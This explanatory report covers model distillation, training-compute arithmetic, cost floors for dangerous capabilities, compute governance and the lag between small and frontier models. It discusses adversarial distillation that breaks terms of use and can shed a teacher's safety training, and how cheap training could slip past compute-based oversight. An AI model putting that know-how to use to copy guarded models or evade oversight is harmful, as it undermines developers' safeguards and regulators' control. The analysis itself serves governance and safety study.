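# Distillation and the rising capability of small language models

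## What are distillation, capability density and a cost floor?

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Companies distill their own large models to get small ones that are cheap to run, and outsiders distill models whose inner workings they cannot see. Either way, the student gains some of the teacher's abilities without developers having to repeat the work that produced them.

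Small language models have become much better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, has roughly 20 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, released in 2020. The research institute Epoch AI points out that the newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both models took the same amount of computation to train. Distillation may account for part of such gains, but researchers still disagree about how much.

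The harder question for safety is whether distillation lowers the minimum cost of obtaining abilities that could do great harm. It might instead only copy abilities that someone first had to build a very large model to reach.

### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. A page of English is several hundred tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Usage varies, but a "small" model today has from under a billion to a few tens of billions of parameters, while the largest open models have more than a trillion.

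Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. In one part of post-training, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models, and distillation is most often used here. In another part, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many current models have learned this way to write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text, before the final answer.

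Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores can mislead because developers can tune a model to a benchmark without making it equally good at real work. Capability density is based on these scores. It is the size a reference model would need to match a given model's score, divided by the given model's actual size. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

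An open-weight model, whether small or very large, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers use it through an app or a paid programming interface. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, separates authorized distillation, which happens within a company or under a permissive license, from adversarial distillation, which often relies on covert access and breaks the owner's terms of use. A company that distills its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activations or on the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. An outsider distilling a closed model normally gets only the finished text. How well the copy works then depends partly on how many outputs the outsider can collect and how much computing power is available to train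 on them. The Forum worries most that the student can end up with the teacher's skills but little of its safety training.

### Two rules of arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Two rough rules cover most of what one needs to know about it, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model with N parameters processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

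training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Those are the published parameter and token counts for the smallest of Meta's first Llama 3 models, and Epoch AI lists the same FLOP total in its table of training runs. Running the model takes about 16 billion FLOP per token, so it would have to process 45 trillion tokens, three times its training data, to use as much compute as its training did.

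The rules leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were short compared with the width of their models, but it becomes significant with very long documents. Many recent large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these N should count only the active parameters. Reinforcement learning requires further computation because the model must generate its attempts before it can learn from them.

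| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Running compute per token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed EU example | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.2 billion |
| Unnamed EU example | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 7.6 billion |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 810 billion |

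The first two rows come from worked examples in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI providers. The model with 0.6 billion parameters took more compute to train than the one with 3.8 billion because its developer used eleven times as many tokens, so a small model is not necessarily cheap to make. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that, for a fixed compute budget, the 6ND rule implies a direct trade-off between parameters and tokens. Developers of small models choose few parameters and many tokens. A company with many users can save money overall by spending more than necessary on training a small model, because it pays for training once but pays to run the model with every token. This looks wasteful if judged by training compute alone, since Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same performance on fewer tokens.

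The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary figures, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 700 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter example. The largest runs in late 2026 probably use more, since frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. OpenAI said that the training run for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

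The number of operations in a run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. If 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 100 days at half their peak speed, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips are several times faster, so a run like Astra's could well have passed 10²⁷ FLOP.

### What a capability costs

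The resources needed to reach a given capability depend on who is developing the model and when, so the compute used in one training run is not a general measure of them.

First-achievement cost is what it takes to reach a capability that no model yet has. It includes the final training run, but also experiments and failed ideas, which can account for more of the cost than the run itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained in a podcast remark, cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a company wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before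 it commits to a large run.

Reproduction cost is the cost of matching a capability that another model already has. The second developer knows the capability is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and may be able to train directly on the first model's outputs. In that last case, the main costs are collecting the outputs and training the student. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a price of $50 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens would cost $50,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model. It is unclear whether a billion tokens would be enough to copy anything important. If the first model is open-weight, reproduction may require only a download, and distillation is then useful for shrinking the model to fit on cheaper hardware.

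Official counts of training compute do not exactly match either cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should leave out exploratory research and failed experiments whose results they discard. They may also leave out the compute that trained a teacher. They must count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including samples they reject. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. For a distilled student, the resulting figure is much closer to reproduction cost than to first-achievement cost.

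Running cost is what a user pays to use a finished model. It follows the 2N rule, multiplied by the number of tokens the task needs, so a long reasoning trace can make even a small model expensive per answer. Epoch AI estimates that the running cost for a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A company can spend more than ever on training and still sell the resulting model for less per token, so these price drops don't show that powerful models are getting cheaper to build, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of that.

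The cost floor is the least an actor must spend to obtain a capability, given what already exists. Before any model has the capability, the floor is the cost of the cheapest way to develop it for the first time. Afterwards, it may drop to the cost of reproducing it, or close to nothing if someone publishes the model's parameters. The floor also differs between actors at any given moment, since a group that can query the best closed model has more options than one that cannot.

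### Why the floor matters

A dangerous capability here means serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously against human control. This definition sets no exact threshold, and specialists would disagree about where to put one. OpenAI has set its own thresholds, and Astra is its first model to meet the one it labels "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios describes that level as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI reports that in tests with the production safeguards off, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run arbitrary code inside hardened web browsers. The public version refuses to write such exploits, but a copy would not necessarily refuse.

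Many proposals for keeping such capabilities out of the wrong hands rest on the assumption that building them takes an enormous amount of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments that track computing power could see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources toward beneficial uses, and enforce prohibitions. Large clusters are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, and estimates that the largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Some law already links compute to danger. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

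The 8-billion-parameter model falls below that line by a factor of 14. At half of peak speed, training it would take about 400,000 H100-hours, or 1,000 chips running for 17 days. That would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Colossus 2 could, on paper, do the same work in about 15 minutes. Oversight aimed at industrial-scale computing is, by design, unlikely to detect a job of this size. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recommends targeting only the hardware of real concern and exempting the vast majority of the world's computers. That is sensible as long as dangerous models stay large or expensive to train.

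Supporters of compute governance know that this may not last. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that progress in hardware and software will weaken many of the mechanisms it proposes, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the diffusion of AI capabilities among the developments that could do so. Epoch AI says that soon after the best models can help a novice develop a bioweapon, novices may have enough compute to train such models themselves. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a capability that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 7 × 10²³ FLOP after a little under three years. The same fall would take more than nine years at the twofold rate and less than two at the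 fiftyfold rate.

The effect of limits on big clusters depends on where such a fall comes from. If it comes from better training methods, a modest cluster will eventually be enough even if nobody has built a large model, and the limits can only delay this. If it comes mostly from students learning from teachers, somebody has to build the teacher first. Limits on big clusters would then still govern when a dangerous capability first appears, and its later spread would depend on who can get the teacher's outputs or parameters.

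## How does distillation work, and when does it save compute?

Someone who has the teacher's parameters can use any distillation method. Outsiders usually have only the teacher's finished text, which carries less information per token but has still been enough for a good deal of copying.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The standard method goes back to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, as Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues recount in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these logits, z, into probabilities that add up to 1:

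p(a) = exp(z(a) / τ) / Σ exp(z(b) / τ), with the sum running over all tokens b

The temperature, τ, is 1 by default, and a higher value flattens the probabilities. In ordinary pretraining, the target is the token that actually came next, which counts as having probability 1 while every other token has probability 0. Distillation replaces that target with the teacher's probabilities:

loss = −τ² × Σ p_teacher(a) × ln p_student(a)

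The teacher's and student's probabilities use the same temperature, τ, and the factor τ² keeps the adjustments to the student roughly the same size when the developer changes τ.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens could follow. The teacher's logits are 4 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The student, which has not yet learned the answer, has logits of 2, 2 and 0.

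| Next token | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 86.7% | 66.5% | 46.8% |
| Sydney | 11.7% | 24.5% | 46.8% |
| Melbourne | 1.6% | 9.0% | 6.3% |

At τ = 1 the student's loss is about 0.79. A perfect copy of the teacher would score 0.44, the minimum, because the teacher gives some probability to wrong answers. Each training step moves a logit in proportion to the difference between the target and the student's probability, so here it raises the logit for Canberra, lowers Sydney's a lot and lowers Melbourne's a little. Ordinary training on the word "Canberra" would keep pushing the probabilities of both wrong answers toward zero. The teacher's target leaves Sydney about seven times as likely as Melbourne, so a single example also gives some information about which mistakes are more reasonable. Hinton and colleagues thought this extra information,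 sometimes called dark knowledge, was why distillation works. Others have proposed that distillation reduces noise in training or keeps the student from fitting its data too closely, and there is still no consensus.

A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight. Earlier studies often found this helpful, but Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1. They suspect the results differ because the earlier studies reused their training data many times.

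This method requires the teacher's probabilities at every position in the training text, and the two models must share a vocabulary. Anyone with the teacher's parameters can compute these probabilities and can also build the student from the teacher. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 down to 3 billion parameters by removing the parts that mattered least. They then trained the smaller model on 126 billion tokens, with half the loss coming from the teacher's probabilities and half from the real next tokens. The student scored 28.5% on MMLU, against 26.2% for a rival pruning method that used twice as many tokens. This result favors distillation but is not very useful, since the original model scored 46% and guessing gives 25%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the student scored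 31.6, close to its teacher's 32.0.

### Training on the teacher's text

An outsider can collect prompts, have the teacher answer them, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. The loss is the same as in ordinary training, and the student's vocabulary can differ from the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this text-only form to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. In the Australia example, the student's training data would contain the word "Canberra" and nothing about Sydney or Melbourne, unless the outsider collected many answers to the same prompt.

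Distillation can also happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, notes that the web pages used to pretrain the base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

In 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, checked this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations shared online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

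But on the MMLU benchmark, coding problems and factual questions, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data didn't. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on an older one, one copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout. The crowd workers, most of whom lacked the expertise or time to check the content, had been judging style.

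Copying ChatGPT worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about the kind of facts found on Wikipedia, and a model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. They concluded that matching ChatGPT across the board would take a dataset much closer in size to a pretraining dataset, and that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

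### Reasoning traces

A student model can learn from a teacher's reasoning traces using existing training algorithms and only the teacher's text output, provided the teacher's owner shows the full traces. Most of the compute goes into producing a teacher that generates good traces.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained a base model of 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning scores a group of attempts at the same question, then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, each up to tens of thousands of tokens long. The score depended only on whether the final answer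 was correct and in the right format. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1 reached 79.8%.

DeepSeek then trained smaller open models to imitate R1's traces. It compared a 32-billion-parameter student made this way with the same base model given reinforcement learning directly. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled model did better and also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. Distillation probably worked better than direct reinforcement learning because a weaker model seldom solves hard problems by itself. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their rewards all equal the group's average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Distillation avoids this because a correct trace gives the student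 a target at every token.

The comparison is good evidence that a developer with a small model and access to a strong teacher should try distillation before reinforcement learning. However, it covers only one base model and one reinforcement learning recipe. It also compares the students' final scores without counting the compute used to train R1 toward the distilled model's total, and whether to count that compute is central to the dispute over how much distillation saves.

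R1's students showed that text alone can transfer real ability, at least in mathematics and programming. This is fairly consistent with the 2023 study, despite the apparent conflict. DeepSeek's students started from much better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended. Their training text included the steps to an answer, whereas the ChatGPT conversations mostly contained answers alone. It also concentrated on subjects where a program can check the result, which makes it closer to the narrow copying that had worked in 2023 than to an attempt to imitate everything. The study's warning about style still applies to abilities that are harder to check.

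### On-policy distillation

A student trained on its teacher's text learns only to continue text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and one wrong step can lead to text unlike anything in its training data. Song and Zheng cite an older result from robotics and game playing: if an imitator makes errors at a small rate ε in familiar situations, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as ε × T². In the worst case, a trace ten times as long could accumulate a hundred times as much error.

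On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write first. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token in the student's text. Training raises the student's probability for tokens that have a higher probability under the teacher than under the student, and lowers it for the rest. In the Australia example, the teacher's probability for "Sydney" is a quarter of the student's, so if the student writes "Sydney", training lowers the student's probability for that token.

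The usual loss here is the reverse KL divergence, which averages ln(p_student / p_teacher) over the tokens the student is likely to produce. Hinton's loss averages over the tokens the teacher is likely to produce. When the student is too small to match the teacher fully, Hinton's loss makes it spread probability over all the teacher's options, while the reverse KL makes it concentrate on some of them and match those well. Song and Zheng point out that if the developer scores only the tokens the student wrote, the student learns that Sydney was a poor choice but not what to write instead. A good token that the student almost never produces gets little direct reinforcement.

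The standard form uses the teacher's probabilities for any text the student generates. Getting them requires either the teacher's parameters or a service that returns these probabilities, so this form suits companies distilling their own models and anyone using an open-weight teacher. The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is a second copy of the student that is given the solution or some feedback before it grades the student's attempt. This extra information lets it grade the attempt better than the student could without it.

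### A scaling law for distillation

Mixed results had made it hard to know when distillation was worthwhile. Google's Gemma models and Apple's foundation models benefited from distillation during pretraining, but another group reported that distillation made its models worse. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple ran the largest controlled study of distillation they know of, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens.

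The researchers measured cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over text the model had not trained on, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the correct token. The students were trained to match only the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1, on a different portion of the data than the teacher had used.

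To separate the influences on the student, the researchers varied them in turn. They distilled six teachers, of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, into students of many sizes with the compute held fixed. They also took four fixed students and varied the size and training data of the teachers. The teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through the loss they produced: two teachers with the same loss were equally good, even if one was much larger. The resulting law is

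Lₛ = Lₜ + g × (A / Nₛ^α + B / Dₛ^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ the teacher's. Nₛ is the number of parameters in the student and Dₛ the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols in the bracket are constants that the researchers estimated from their data. As the student gets larger or trains for longer, the bracket shrinks and its loss approaches the teacher's. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student:

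g = Lₜ^(−c₀) × (1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are further constants. A better teacher lowers the first term of the law, Lₜ, but raises g. At first the drop in Lₜ is larger, so the student improves, but eventually the rise in g outweighs it and a better teacher makes the student worse. The law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used to estimate the constants.

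### The capacity gap

Researchers had noticed this turning point before and called it the capacity gap. In the Apple experiments, the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities grew steadily as the teacher improved, so the student matched the teacher less and less closely.

A better teacher can produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues prove this in a simplified mathematical setting, and a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose a task has 16 equally important components, each with a correct weight of 1, and the student can represent only the first four. The squares of each model's weights can add up to at most 4. A small teacher that represents the same four components as the student gives each the correct weight of 1. A large teacher represents all 16, so to stay within the limit it gives each a weight of 0.5. The large teacher is better overall, with a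 total error of 2 against about 3.5 for the small one. But its student does slightly worse than the small teacher's student, with an error of 3.6 instead of 3.5. The student can ignore the 12 components it can't represent, but the four weights it copies are too small because the large teacher had to fit those 12 within the same limit.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed a rule that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the size of the student. The rule fitted their small models almost perfectly. A 3-billion-parameter student made from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 28.5% on MMLU, while one made from the 13-billion-parameter version scored 26.8%, although the larger teacher was much stronger. However, each student was a cut-down version of its own teacher, so the larger teacher's student had also lost more. Busbridge and colleagues regard the rule as a special case that holds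 when every teacher is trained on the most efficient amount of data for its size. In a toy experiment, they trained a teacher on more data without changing its size, and its student still eventually got worse.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the capacity gap may matter less when the student copies only text, because text leaves out most of the detail in the teacher's probabilities that a small student finds hard to match. DeepSeek's results seem to support this, since R1, with 671 billion parameters, produced an excellent student with 32 billion. But R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so it's hard to say how large the gap was. Nobody has measured a scaling law for text-only distillation with the care of the Apple study, so neither an outsider copying a far larger closed model nor the model's owner can rely on the capacity gap to predict the result.

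A student can also outperform its teacher. In the Apple experiments, students larger than their teachers sometimes reached a lower loss than the teachers had, if the students had enough compute. This happened with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters. With much more distillation data, the student's loss rose again toward the teacher's. The researchers can explain this rise, because a larger student shown enough of the teacher's output will eventually reproduce it exactly, but they can't explain why the student does better before then.

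### The cost of the teacher

The compute for distilling a model has up to three parts:

compute ≈ 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

The first part is the compute for training the student. The second is for running the teacher, with its Nₜ parameters, over the student's training data. The third is for training the teacher on its own Dₜ tokens, if it hasn't already been trained. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count than these 6N and 2N rules. For a student with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with the parameters and training data of Llama 3 8B, training the student takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP and running the teacher takes 1.6 × 10²². Training the teacher takes 7.2 × 10²³, forty times as much as training the student.

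| Situation | Compute in the example (FLOP) | Cheaper method, according to Busbridge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher exists, with its probabilities already stored | 1.8 × 10²² | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Teacher exists but has to process the data | 3.4 × 10²² | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Teacher needs training; stored probabilities can serve many students | 7.4 × 10²³ for the first student | Ordinary training for one student; possibly distillation for many |
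| Teacher needs training and serves one student | 7.5 × 10²³ | Ordinary training |

With enough compute, ordinary training catches up with distillation, because distillation speeds up learning without changing what a model of a given size can represent. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the best model of that size, which distillation can match only with an ideally chosen teacher. Larger students take longer to reach their limits, so ordinary training needs more compute to catch up. A company training a very small model with a very large amount of compute may be better off without a teacher.

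If someone needs only one student and has no teacher, ordinary training is the better use of compute. The 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP in the last row could instead train the 3-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the opposite result would mean that training through another model was more efficient than learning directly from the data. The calculation changes when the teacher has other uses. If forty students shared the teacher, each one's share of the teacher's training compute would equal the compute used to train that student. A company that sells access to its largest model has already paid to train a teacher.

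These conclusions apply to pretraining on English web text, with full access to the teacher's probabilities. Models with lower loss did better on simple language tasks, but most scored close to chance on MMLU and on grade-school mathematics problems, and none had reasoning training. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for text-only distillation too, but say they can't be sure. The study is therefore a good guide to making a small general-purpose base model, but it provides little evidence about copying the skills that set current reasoning models apart.

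### Copying skills learned by reinforcement learning

For those skills, the saving looks much larger. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls distillation "much, much cheaper than the RL itself", especially when the student is the base model that the reinforcement learning started from. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into attempts that teach the model little, and a student can skip them. Redwood Research is less confident about pretraining, where it expects some saving but doesn't know whether distilling from GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the compute. The saving could be greater if the developer wants only some of the teacher's abilities.

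In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) compared the FLOP used by on-policy distillation and GRPO. The student models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and came mostly from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family. In one experiment, GRPO brought a 4-billion-parameter base model to 33.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 10.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The researchers then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. With one attempt per question, the copy reached the same score after 0.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a fiftyfold saving. This is within the 50- to 100-fold range that Thinking Machines Lab claimed in 2025.

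Distillation saves compute only for the second model, because the first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues point out that distilling a single skill is pointless for the original developer, who already has the model that the student is supposed to match.

When the teacher was instead a separately trained Qwen3 model, even one with 32 billion parameters, GRPO generally gave better accuracy for the same compute. On programming problems, GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 46.4% with 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Distillation from the 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7%, after more than a hundred times as much compute. Liu and colleagues also tried mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and that a 4-billion-parameter teacher usually solved. GRPO still did better on new problems of the same kind, even though this setup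 should have been ideal for distillation.

Part of the trouble was the compute needed per token. GRPO uses about 10 FLOP per student parameter for each token the student writes, and distillation adds 2 FLOP per teacher parameter. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, that raises the total from 17 billion to 81 billion FLOP per token. The students also tended to write increasingly long answers until they hit the length limit. The deeper problem may be that the student and teacher gave high probability to different tokens. Students generally came closer to their teachers when the two had similar lists of likely next tokens at the start, which fits Song and Zheng's point that this kind of training can't easily introduce a token that isn't already on the student's list.

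Stronger teachers from the same model family did not produce better students. Liu and colleagues gave the 8- and 14-billion-parameter base models the same reinforcement learning as the 4-billion-parameter one, and both became stronger than it. Their students peaked at 34.5% and 33.0%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's student reached 35.8%, higher than its teacher's 33.9%. In a test with a different model family, Olmo 3, the teacher scored 40% and its student 51%. The researchers have no explanation for such a large gain.

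These results are consistent with the R1 comparison because the two studies measured different things. DeepSeek compared the quality of the final small models, using complete traces from a far stronger teacher, while Liu and colleagues compared improvement per unit of compute and tested only the plain form of on-policy distillation. Variations might do better. With one attempt per question, distillation from outside teachers did beat GRPO on mathematics, though not on programming. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a variant in which a 4-billion-parameter student learned to write shorter answers from an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO. After an early phase, each training step took less time than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the teacher also had to be run.

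Distillation can also save compute even when counting the compute used to train the teachers. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled both into a single student. Training the two specialists took 10.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and merging them took 0.55 × 10¹⁸. The whole procedure needed 42% less compute than training one model on both subjects together to the same score. With four subjects, the saving was 32%. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese open-weight models from 2026, both used this kind of merging. The student can be as large as its teachers, and distillation has become an ordinary step in building large models.

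## How closely do small models follow the largest ones?

Developers of small models usually combine distillation with better data, longer training and reinforcement learning, and they rarely publish how much each contributed. Researchers can more easily measure the combined effect by counting the months between a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) reaching a given score and a small model matching it.

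In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far models that fit on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models. It found that an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The card's memory limits the size of the model. Epoch AI assumed that users compress each parameter to about 4 bits, or 0.54 bytes with overhead, and that an 8,000-token text takes up about 6.6 GiB and other software 2 GiB. This leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on the older RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on the RTX 5090. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 GiB for the text alone, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters. Part of the progress in the study came from the newer card, which allowed larger models into the comparison.

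Epoch AI looked for the best models under these limits on a public leaderboard of open models and in the results of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It used developers' own scores, which tend to be slightly higher, only where it had no independent ones. It then fitted one straight line to the record scores of small open models and another to those of frontier models, and measured the average time between the lines.

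| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

The first three lags are not independent, since the composite included both exams. On LM Arena, by contrast, the lag was more than a year. Its users ask their own questions, so developers can't prepare for a fixed list. Votes depend partly on style, although Epoch AI used scores that adjust for it. Small models were also catching up on this measure, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

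Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The study also relied on published scores, so the measured lag may not reflect accuracy lost when users compress a model to fit the card.

### Small and open-weight models

Open-weight models can be very large, though people often treat "open-weight" and "small" as the same thing. Model names add to the confusion, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters. The best open-weight models are often even larger, and need a rack of expensive chips.

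In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that between January and May the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This widely cited figure concerns larger models. The highest-scoring open model in Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, has about a trillion parameters.

The four-month lag depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Requiring the open model's main estimate to be higher would raise the lag to six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag of about seven months, since Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

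The same index gives a rough update for small models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 eleven months before that release, and OpenAI's o3 had reached about 147 ten months before it. Qwen 3.5 Flash was 3 points behind Kimi K2.5, then among the best open models, and 12 points behind Google's newest closed model. This is only one model, with a 90% interval of 141 to 151, but its score suggests a lag near the long end of the 2025 range and places it well behind the largest open models.

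### Small models of late 2026

The small models released since then score much higher, at least in their developers' tests. Alibaba published the parameters of Qwen3.8-27B on August 14, 2026. It has 27 billion parameters, while the largest model in the series has 2.4 trillion. The Chinese outlet Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技) lists Alibaba's results in *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026). The model scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and 73.0 on command-line coding. Its predecessor of the same size scored 53.5 and 63.4.

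*刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), a launch report from another Chinese outlet, 智东西, adds that the model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro and on a computer-use test. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship only six months earlier. The report also cites an AI blogger who cautioned that most of the scores came from Alibaba and still needed outside checks.

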